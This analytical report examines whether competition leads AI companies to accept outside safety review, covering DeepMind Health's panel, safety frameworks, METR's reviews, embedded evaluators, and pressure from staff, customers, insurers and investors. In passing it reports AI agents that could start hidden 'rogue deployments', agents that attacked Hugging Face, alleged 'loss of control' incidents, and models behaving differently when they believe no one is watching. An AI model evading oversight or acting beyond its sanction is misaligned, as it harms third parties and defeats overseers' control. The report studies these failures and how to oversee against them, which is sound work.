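B may have a third option. It could hire a reviewer, show the reviewer very little, keep a veto over the report and announce that independent experts have examined its models. If the people who impose the penalty can't tell this from a real review, and the imitation is worth 2.5 to B, then B would choose it over a real review, which is worth 2, and over staying closed, which is worth less than 2. This is symbolic adoption, in which a company adopts a practice in name but avoids the part that constrains it.

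A larger penalty for staying closed wouldn't help. Even if B lost 100 by staying closed, it would still choose the imitation, because the imitation escapes the penalty. A would also have done better to stay closed if competing with an imitator leaves it with less than 1, and a company that foresees this will not go first. A could also offer an imitation itself.

The remedy is to make imitations easier to spot. Suppose people see through an imitation with probability *d* and then impose a penalty of *p*. The imitation is worth 2.5 − *dp* on average, which is less than 2 if *dp* is above 0.5. With a penalty of 1.5, people would have to catch more than a third of imitations, and with a penalty of 2, more than a quarter. To catch them, people need to know who controlled the report and what the reviewer couldn't see.

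A rival could copy only Anthropic's lowest level of review, which requires the company's permission to publish, and still say truthfully that it was following Anthropic. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The White House accord doesn't rule out copying the lowest level, since it promises only "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

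Even the most open arrangement leaves a lot undisclosed. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for METR's finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That reason is plausible, but readers had to take much of a consequential estimate on trust. A rival that closely followed Anthropic's example would also withhold this kind of evidence.

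OpenAI's programme falls somewhere between a full copy and a superficial imitation. Its terms are narrower than Altman promised, but METR has some freedom to set its own priorities, and OpenAI intends to have METR assess its monitoring again, according to Mowshowitz. Those last two features suggest that the programme is not just for show.

Weak copies can also improve, or give lawmakers something to build on. The safety frameworks differed in quality, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such documents, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its original policy. It is less certain whether weak reviews will develop in the same way, because their terms are often in confidential contracts, where readers can't compare them as they can published frameworks.

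### From two companies to many

A company that stays closed after another opens stands out less in a large industry than in an industry of two. Suppose critics can impose a total penalty of 3, spread evenly over the closed companies, and each company gains 1 by staying closed. If one of ten companies opens, the other nine each suffer a penalty of a third, so none of them follows. The penalty exceeds 1 only when no more than two companies remain closed, so eight would have to open for other reasons before the pressure moved the last two.

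A lone holdout probably attracts more criticism than one of several, though critics don't divide their attention evenly among holdouts. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised xAI in 2025, he could say that publishing system cards was customary and name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that did it. In late 2026, critics could not yet say the same about embedded evaluators.

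Developers abroad are harder to influence. All six signatories of the accord are American. A Chinese developer that sells mainly in China has little to fear from American officials or employees, and it may not want American reviewers in its offices. It still affects the American companies' decisions if they expect to lose business to it while they host reviewers. The American companies may exaggerate this danger, but the fear alone could stop them from admitting reviewers.

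Outsiders can test an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without the developer's help, but they still can't see how the company trained it. External review before release also matters more for these models, because a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2025, OpenAI had METR review the methods it used to test gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for dangerous abilities, and METR published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

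Penalties are also weaker for developers of downloadable models. A business that runs such a model on its own computers may never deal with the developer, so it has no contract to cancel. It may not care whether the developer admits reviewers, especially if the model is free.

How much these holdouts matter depends on the purpose of openness. If the aim is to tell the public more about the companies it depends on most, each review helps, even if half the industry refuses. Preventing a catastrophe requires wider participation, because a single careless developer could cause one. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem" and argues that a race to the top must go together with "lifting up the floor", or raising the minimum standard for the companies that come last.

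## What happened when a company went first

AI companies have tried to lead by example at least four times. In 2016 DeepMind's health business let nine outsiders examine almost anything they liked. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and in 2025 it had METR review its first risk report. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host evaluators permanently. Almost nobody copied DeepMind Health. Other companies took up versions of Anthropic's three ideas within months, but they generally left out the parts that would have constrained them most.

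### Nine reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build software for hospitals. Its first product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses at London's Royal Free Hospital about acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. The app used no AI, only a standard formula from the National Health Service (NHS). But it needed patient records, and many people disliked the idea of a Google-owned company holding them. DeepMind expected criticism and announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health.

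The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described the terms of its work in its first annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, appointed nine reviewers, none of whom he had known before. He looked for people with relevant expertise who "did not hold back". They signed a simple pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers needed some persuading. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom the panel could hire without the company's approval. The reviewers chose their own subjects, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and were required only to publish a report every year.

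Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. He says in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the reviewers could see anything except confidential patient data, and that DeepMind had no say over what they wrote. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went that far in 2026, since both kept a right to redact.

In the first year, the panel used its freedom to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre. The panel then published the firm's findings in full, including a few minor failings.

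The panel also took on a legal question that could have ended the business. Critics argued that DeepMind had more control over the Royal Free's records than the law allows a "data processor", a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, spent more than a year investigating. During that time the panel commissioned its own legal opinion, which cleared DeepMind. DeepMind was paying for the opinion, which would normally be a reason to doubt it, but Huppert thinks the company learned which lawyers the panel had hired only afterwards. He writes that the regulator later reached the same view of DeepMind, while finding serious failings at the hospital.

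Huppert, who is judging his own work, credits the panel with "a number of improvements" and writes that DeepMind transformed both its clinical evidence and the way it involved patients. In the panel's second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), DeepMind says it ran interviews, focus groups and a day-long summit, gathered an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, and held its first design session with patients in March 2018. But this work built on a programme that Rosamund Snow, patient editor of the medical journal BMJ, had started with DeepMind in September 2016, so the panel probably doesn't deserve all the credit.

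In its first report, the panel said it hoped other organisations would consider "such a bold step towards transparency". In its second, it set out 12 principles for any company in healthcare technology, including letting staff raise concerns without fear of the consequences and not seeking excessive profits from the public sector. DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against the principles every year.

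By then the panel knew of only one similar body, the Guardian Council at Yoti, a digital identity company. Huppert also asked Microsoft Health whether it would let outsiders audit its code and publish the results. It replied that it didn't need to because it knew its code was secure. Huppert thought buyers should trust a company that admits to minor failings more than one that claims, without proof, to have none. But he mentions no buyer who acted on this, and if there were none, Microsoft Health lost nothing by refusing.

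Openness had a downside for DeepMind. Huppert found that journalists, who were used to sanitised company reports, sometimes mistook the panel's criticisms for hints of something much worse. He concluded that the panel had not shown that DeepMind Health was trustworthy, partly because the panel hadn't existed long enough for people to get used to its work.

After two and a half years, DeepMind Health ended in an internal reorganisation. Its research returned to the main part of DeepMind, and its work with hospitals became part of Google Health. Neither DeepMind nor Google Health set up an equivalent panel, so the review did not continue even inside the corporate group that had invented it. Google never had to explain why it was dismissing nine well-known critics, because the business they reviewed no longer existed. According to Huppert, some of the improvements carried on.

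The lack of confidentiality also limited what the reviewers could learn. DeepMind Health couldn't tell them about matters at Alphabet, its parent, or about some dealings with other organisations, because those required non-disclosure agreements. The METR team at Anthropic later signed binding confidentiality agreements, and in return it saw things that Anthropic would never have shown to people free to repeat them.

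### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was mainly meant to tell the public in advance when the company would stop. If a model reached certain dangerous abilities before the right safeguards were ready, Anthropic would not train or release it. The policy didn't let outsiders into the company, but they could at least compare its later conduct with that promise.

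OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies, so the idea wasn't originally Anthropic's. This may have made it easier for other companies to adopt them, since they could use an outsider's template without appearing to copy a competitor.

OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic. The short gap makes a direct response plausible, but OpenAI had also made promises that November at Bletchley Park in England, where governments had gathered the leading companies for a safety summit.

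For the companies that came later, the governments' influence is clearer. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) issued an update on its promises on 7 February, just before the Paris meeting. Meta published its framework that month, 17 months after Anthropic's. The long delay suggests that the deadline influenced Meta more than a wish to match a rival did.

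Frameworks spread further than any other practice in this history. By METR's count, 11 companies besides Anthropic have published one. These companies copied the form well, but the promise to stop was less durable.

Anthropic weakened its policy in stages. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the company's announcement of an earlier revision, which made the policy "more flexible and nuanced" but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that by that summer, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or dropped theirs.

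The other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting commitments, but OpenAI moved to loosen its own before Anthropic did. It added a clause about relaxing its requirements in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. All these companies feared losing ground to a less careful rival, and each could have decided independently to loosen its commitments.

Companies still publish the documents, although the promise did not last. OpenAI now writes its framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act as well as its own policy. If Anthropic withdrew its framework, OpenAI would still have to publish something similar.

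### From one company's risk report to four companies

In 2025 Anthropic let an outside reviewer, METR, check its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions by the models that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded in the report that this risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave METR drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October, and METR (2026) later reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report.

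METR then tried something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once, and published the results in its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally, whether or not they sold them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared private information about what those models could do, how the company's staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which confidential facts it could disclose. It then wrote the public report on all four.

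METR wanted to know whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. That depended on whether the agents were able to do it, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

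Companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. They could not veto the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made small changes after they commented. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

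Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public. The report names the four companies that chose to stay, so outsiders can't tell whether others joined and left, or how many frontier developers would accept such a review.

But the right to leave quietly may be why Google and Meta joined. In the two-company game described earlier, a company that opens up alone does worst. Here no company had to go alone, because METR approached the matter as an industry-wide exercise, and none risked a public dispute if it changed its mind. However, a company is under no pressure to stay if nobody would notice it leaving. The four may have taken part because the terms were mild, rather than because any of them feared looking worse than Anthropic.

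The Frontier Risk Report gave the public less information about each company than METR's 2025 review had given about Anthropic. The review said whether METR accepted Anthropic's argument about its own models, but a customer reading the report can't tell whether Google monitors its agents better than Meta does. METR's role had grown in other respects. It was making its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's, and in earlier arrangements it had sometimes needed the company's approval to publish.

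METR believes the whole industry should adopt periodic reviews like this, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026. The second round would reveal more about the companies' motives, because the public knows who took part in the first and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can no longer leave unnoticed.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

The evaluators' work inside the companies began before the promises did. The Frontier Risk Report already drew on an exercise in which METR tested safeguards from inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had suggested it, and METR said it would like to do the same elsewhere. In July OpenAI let in two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. The main events of the year were these:

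| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May | METR has tested safeguards from inside Anthropic |
| 21 July to 11 August | Two outside researchers look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring |
| By about 20 August | Four METR researchers start the work at Anthropic that leads to their November report |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same |
| 22 September | OpenAI publishes principles for outside assessors |
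| Late September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-level access for six METR staff |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four organisations |

The August date is an inference from Mother Jones, which reported that the METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic by the time they published on 5 November.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned a series of trials into a public standard. Amodei described the race to the top as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He proposed that companies host evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could carry out only the first proposal alone, and it committed to doing so.

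According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should get desks, badges, company computers and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement would be permanent.

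The Anthropic co-founder expected every frontier company to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Besides the usual arguments for outside review, he gave a reason that might matter to competitors. If companies agreed to limit how fast they improved their models, each would want to know that the others were complying, and permanent evaluators could check. Evaluators are therefore much more useful to a company worried about cheating once its rivals have them too.

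Sam Altman replied on social media that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He didn't say how many evaluators it would have, for how long or on what terms.

Anthropic took 33 days to announce its programme. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees had received company hardware and office space, and that their access and freedom to publish were close to what Amodei had described. Infobae reports that Anthropic had also started early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents. Whether the access is permanent will only become clear if METR keeps it after publishing something that hurts Anthropic.

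OpenAI took 65 days and signed with four organisations instead of one, on narrower terms than Anthropic's. OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to arrange longer engagements later, according to ITPro, but it has not repeated Altman's promise of employee-like access.

Some of Anthropic's terms did reappear elsewhere. Amodei had ruled out removing findings merely because they were unfavourable, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, contains almost the same rule. OpenAI may have copied it from Amodei, or Apollo may have asked for it. Evaluators can spread good terms from one company to the next because they remember what the last one agreed to. METR is the obvious candidate to do this, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

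### Following a rival or reacting to an incident

OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Anthropic, but both companies were also responding to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei cited the attack as one of his two main reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. Boise State Public Radio mentioned both the attack and Anthropic's announcement as background to Altman's promise. The dates alone don't show how much each of them influenced OpenAI.

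OpenAI's summer exercise began more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI didn't need his example to let outsiders in. But the terms were strict. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own that it had.

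In the summer, OpenAI hosted two researchers for three weeks. By November it was willing to host six people from Apollo for four months. Apollo can also tell readers about redactions, which the summer researchers could not. OpenAI had become considerably more open in three months, but it was still less open than Anthropic.

Amodei's example and the White House accord may each explain part of that change. METR and Redwood had also said they expected more transparency about redactions in future. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI that week, with the state's attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing that lawsuit would have wanted credible outsiders on its premises regardless of what Anthropic was doing.

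Anthropic's influence is clearest in Altman's promise of access like an employee's, the standard Anthropic had proposed a few hours earlier. If OpenAI had only wanted to show it was dealing with an incident, it could have announced another investigation. OpenAI hasn't delivered that access. Anthropic's example seems to have changed what OpenAI said more than what it did, and the programme OpenAI built looks more like an extension of its own summer trial than a response to Anthropic.

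Anthropic had been building its three-level system of reviewers since 2025, Infobae reports, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports before the pledge, so the company wasn't simply reacting to the attack. But Amodei also admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less serious incidents. Both companies known to have embedded evaluators had therefore acknowledged incidents in which their agents went out of control. Google saw Anthropic's example too, but is not publicly known to have announced such a programme. With so few companies this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that companies are more likely to follow an example when they already have incidents to answer for.

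In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls the race to the top "a powerful way to counteract" the commercial pressure to cut corners, and argues that it works best when the leading company starts it. DeepMind's experience casts doubt on that view. It was among the most famous AI companies in the world when it set up its panel, but hospital software companies ignored it. In the same essay, Amodei asks for a law that would include embedded evaluators, which suggests that he doesn't expect every rival to copy Anthropic voluntarily.

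### Where other developers stood in December 2026

Google's leaders have preferred arrangements that would apply to everyone. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an international watchdog that would test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The leading AI companies would pay for it, and independent technical experts would run it. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had consulted virtually every major AI company beforehand, and that Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Thirty days would be much better than the four days SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra. But the praise did not commit anyone to the plan, and Google did not offer to undergo such a review alone while it waited for the others.

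Google has also experimented with a way to test models without exposing secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. "Double-blind" suggests that the tester can't see the developer's model and the developer can't see the tester's questions. If it works, the method could ease the fear of leaks and stop a company from training its model on the test. It wouldn't show how a company supervises its agents, which embedded evaluators can examine.

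Musk's support for Amodei consisted of the words "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he set out no specific policy. But Musk's company signed the White House accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to UA.News. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers were not among the six.

In the table, "not checked" means that a company may have done more. The frameworks are those on METR's February 2025 list. Dates show when a step took place, except for the frameworks, where they show the latest date by which the step had taken place.

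| Developer | Promised or proposed | Done by December 2026 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Proposed a watchdog to test all frontier models before release (July 2026). Signed the White House accord (September 2026) | Safety framework (by February 2025). Took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026). Announced a double-blind testing pilot (August 2026) | None known |
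| Meta | Signed the accord (September 2026) | Safety framework (February 2025). Took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026) | Not checked |
| xAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay without a policy (September 2026). Signed the accord (September 2026) | Safety framework (by February 2025). Released Grok 4 without a system card (July 2025) | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Did not sign the accord in September 2026. Other promises not checked | Safety framework (by February 2025). Declined to submit a report to the Transparency Index (2025). Later steps not checked | Not checked |
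| Amazon | Did not sign the accord in September 2026. Other promises not checked | Safety framework (by February 2025). Named its outside risk evaluators (2025). Later steps not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | Did not sign the accord in September 2026. Other promises not checked | METR tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without the developers' involvement (by September 2026). Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey (by July 2026). Other steps not checked | Not checked |

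## What staff, customers, insurers and investors can do

Competition will make AI companies more open only if someone penalises those that stay closed. If no law does so, the pressure will most likely come from the people a company depends on, such as its staff, customers, insurers and investors. So far they have given outside reviewers little leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and can almost dictate terms to them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

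### Staff

Employees are most likely to recognise a sham review, because they know what the reviewers didn't see. They can warn the public, and they can refuse to work for a company, which hurts it when skilled researchers are scarce.

Staff can change a company's decisions when enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But the OpenAI staff were defending their chief executive, and many had money at stake in a planned share sale. No AI company's workforce has made a comparable threat over outside review.

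Warnings from individual staff are more common. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His former colleague Jacob Coxon had voiced a similar fear when he resigned in September 2026. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. His warning implies that testing a finished model is not enough for outside review.

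Coxon resigned in the week before Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators. His resignation may have added to the pressure, but Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as a main reason for changing his mind.

Staff have had a clearer effect on the secrecy that companies impose on them. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns publicly if no adequate confidential channel existed. The episode somewhat embarrassed OpenAI and removed one obstacle to speaking openly,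 but it didn't give reviewers access to anything. The dismissals of 2026 gave OpenAI's staff a new reason to be careful.

Shares can keep employees quiet without any such agreement. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the day Anthropic listed in November 2026. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee with $10 million in shares could have sold $1 million worth on the first day, while the value of the other $9 million might depend on the share price until May 2027. Warning the public during those months could cost that employee a lot of money. Once employees have sold their shares, though, they can better afford to resign, so the listing may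 eventually make staff more outspoken.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. They receive a special class of shares that vote on a few matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Thezvi reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. But this power is useful mainly to employees who agree with the founders, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the founders are hiding a problem.

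Safety researchers often speak up about harm to the public, so staff care more about outsiders than a purely commercial partner would. These researchers are also the group least likely to accept a superficial review. But most of their colleagues do other work, and a few researchers don't have the leverage that 700 employees had at OpenAI.

### Business customers

Business customers have already made outside security reviews routine. Large buyers usually won't sign with a company that stores their data unless it has a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines its security controls. Many also ask for certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. AI companies supply these documents because they would lose sales without them. The detailed SOC 2 report generally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so a company can satisfy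 its buyers without telling the public much.

The same buyers tend to ask whether the AI company will train on their data, how reliable the service is and who pays if a copyright owner sues. Some also want a certificate under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025. An outside auditor checks that the company has procedures for handling AI risks, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

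Governments are large customers too. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to ask sellers of large language models for a model card, system card or similar document, to help check for political bias. The agencies didn't have to ask whether anyone outside the company had verified the contents. A requirement like that rewards companies for having a system card, even one that discloses little.

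Anthropic's largest customers could ask it for more transparency. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Two customers account for about a fifth of its revenue, and they are commonly guessed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If so, they are unlikely to push for transparency, since SpaceX owns xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card, and Microsoft declined to submit a report to the Transparency Index.

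In the best-documented case of a customer punishing an AI company over safety, the customer wanted fewer safeguards. The Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use. Some scientific customers are also impatient with safeguards. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology block a good deal of legitimate research, and that competitors use this to sell their own more permissive models. He was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but a biologist whose harmless question gets blocked does have a reason to switch to a competitor.

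Customers also value speed. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Buyers who switch to new models this quickly are unlikely to wait a month for an outside review. Price matters too, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices sharply in 2026.

Business buyers still have some interest in safety. The AI companies that sell mainly to them disclose more, and a buyer bears the harm if an AI agent deletes its records. But buyers reward reviews of the risks they bear themselves. They could ask for a wider review in a contract, and a few very large buyers might get one. They would then have to accept delay or a higher price for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

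### Consumers

Consumers have even less influence over outside review, because they seldom notice whether one took place. Anthropic's app became more popular after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that some consumers respond to a public stand. But that dispute was front-page news and easy to understand, while the question of whether a reviewer needs permission to publish is harder to follow and doesn't make the front page.

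Individual users matter commercially. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its share-sale filing, because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. They also bear some risks. Anthropic acknowledges in the same filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development are not yet fully understood, and that children may be especially vulnerable. Parents might therefore demand an independent check on child safety, but they are less likely to demand one on whether an AI agent could sabotage research inside the company.

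### Insurers

A liability insurer pays when a company it covers harms other people, so it has a financial reason to want that harm prevented. It could refuse to cover companies that have had no outside review, or charge them more. It would also want the review to be accurate, because a misleading one could leave it paying for losses it had not expected.

An insurer benefits from preventing losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose an annual review costs $2 million and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If the insurer would have to pay $300 million for a catastrophe, the review saves it an average of $3 million a year and is worth requiring. If the policy limit is $100 million, the review saves the insurer only $1 million a year, less than its cost. If the catastrophe would do $50 billion of damage, the review would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million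 a year under either policy.

AI companies can't buy enough insurance to close this gap. Anthropic warns in its filing, as quoted by CBS News, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be tiny compared with the damage from the worst accidents the companies describe.

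Many insurers would rather avoid AI risks than examine them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its management and professional liability policies. It applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI.

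When an insurer excludes AI-related losses, the business using AI takes on more risk, however careful the developer was. A developer therefore gains nothing under such a policy by admitting an outside reviewer. The exclusions could still help indirectly if uninsured customers start asking developers for better evidence or for a promise to pay for damage.

A few specialist insurers tie cover to an assessment. Armilla, a Canadian company that sells policies through Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring it. One of its policies can pay out if the system later performs much worse than in that assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that announced its plans in 2025, combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1. Under the standard, outside auditors check a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its AI agents misbehave, with new tests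 every three months.

These arrangements encourage substantive assessment to some extent, because somebody loses money if the assessment is wrong. Repeated testing also makes sense for systems that change often. But the arrangements mostly concern products that businesses use, such as a customer service agent that gives false information or leaks data. An assessor could approve such a product without seeing how the developer trained the underlying model or supervises its own agents.

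### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Investors can refuse to buy shares or, once they own some, vote against management. Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence so far of what investors want to know about safety. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the public version followed on 26 October.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic's filing gives 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that a model's awareness of being tested seriously limits the company's ability to judge whether the model is safe, and that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors. thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down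 only if the whole industry does.

Investors who wanted to reward safety spending would have needed a figure they could compare across companies and over time. Anthropic left out how much it spends on safety, although it had separately disclosed that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft, found that the company described the returns on safety spending as uncertain but also said it believed "the market will reward it".

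Investors reacted much more visibly to growth than to safety. Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after it disclosed some financial details, though AI shares were falling generally at the time. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November, five days after METR published its report from inside the company, and then sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Nothing suggests that buyers paid extra because of the outside review. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June even though xAI is among the least transparent developers, but most of its buyers were presumably more interested in rockets and satellites.

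OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 does not show that investors are demanding better safety evidence. Altman cited AI safety when he announced the decision in September, but he was describing his own concern about the technology. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

Listing could make caution harder. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Anthropic's voting rules offer some protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders together have 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, while the trust can elect most of the directors. Shareholders other than the founders therefore can't force Anthropic to expel its evaluators or to keep them, even if they all vote together.

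### What shareholders can enforce

Listed companies risk being sued by shareholders if they describe a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw that had exposed the data of people using Google+, its social network. In its next quarterly reports, it told shareholders that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over this to proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. A listed AI company that learned of a serious incident and kept warning only that one "could" happen would run a similar risk. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore make companies disclose incidents that matter to the share price.

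Mandatory disclosure to investors is less useful for incidents that mainly hurt people outside the company. The SEC requires a listed company to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers attacks that compromise the company's own systems or data. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into a listed hospital chain, the hospital chain might have to file a report while Anthropic did not.

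Fear of lawsuits also encourages long, vague warnings, because a general warning of catastrophe protects a company fairly well and commits it to little. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

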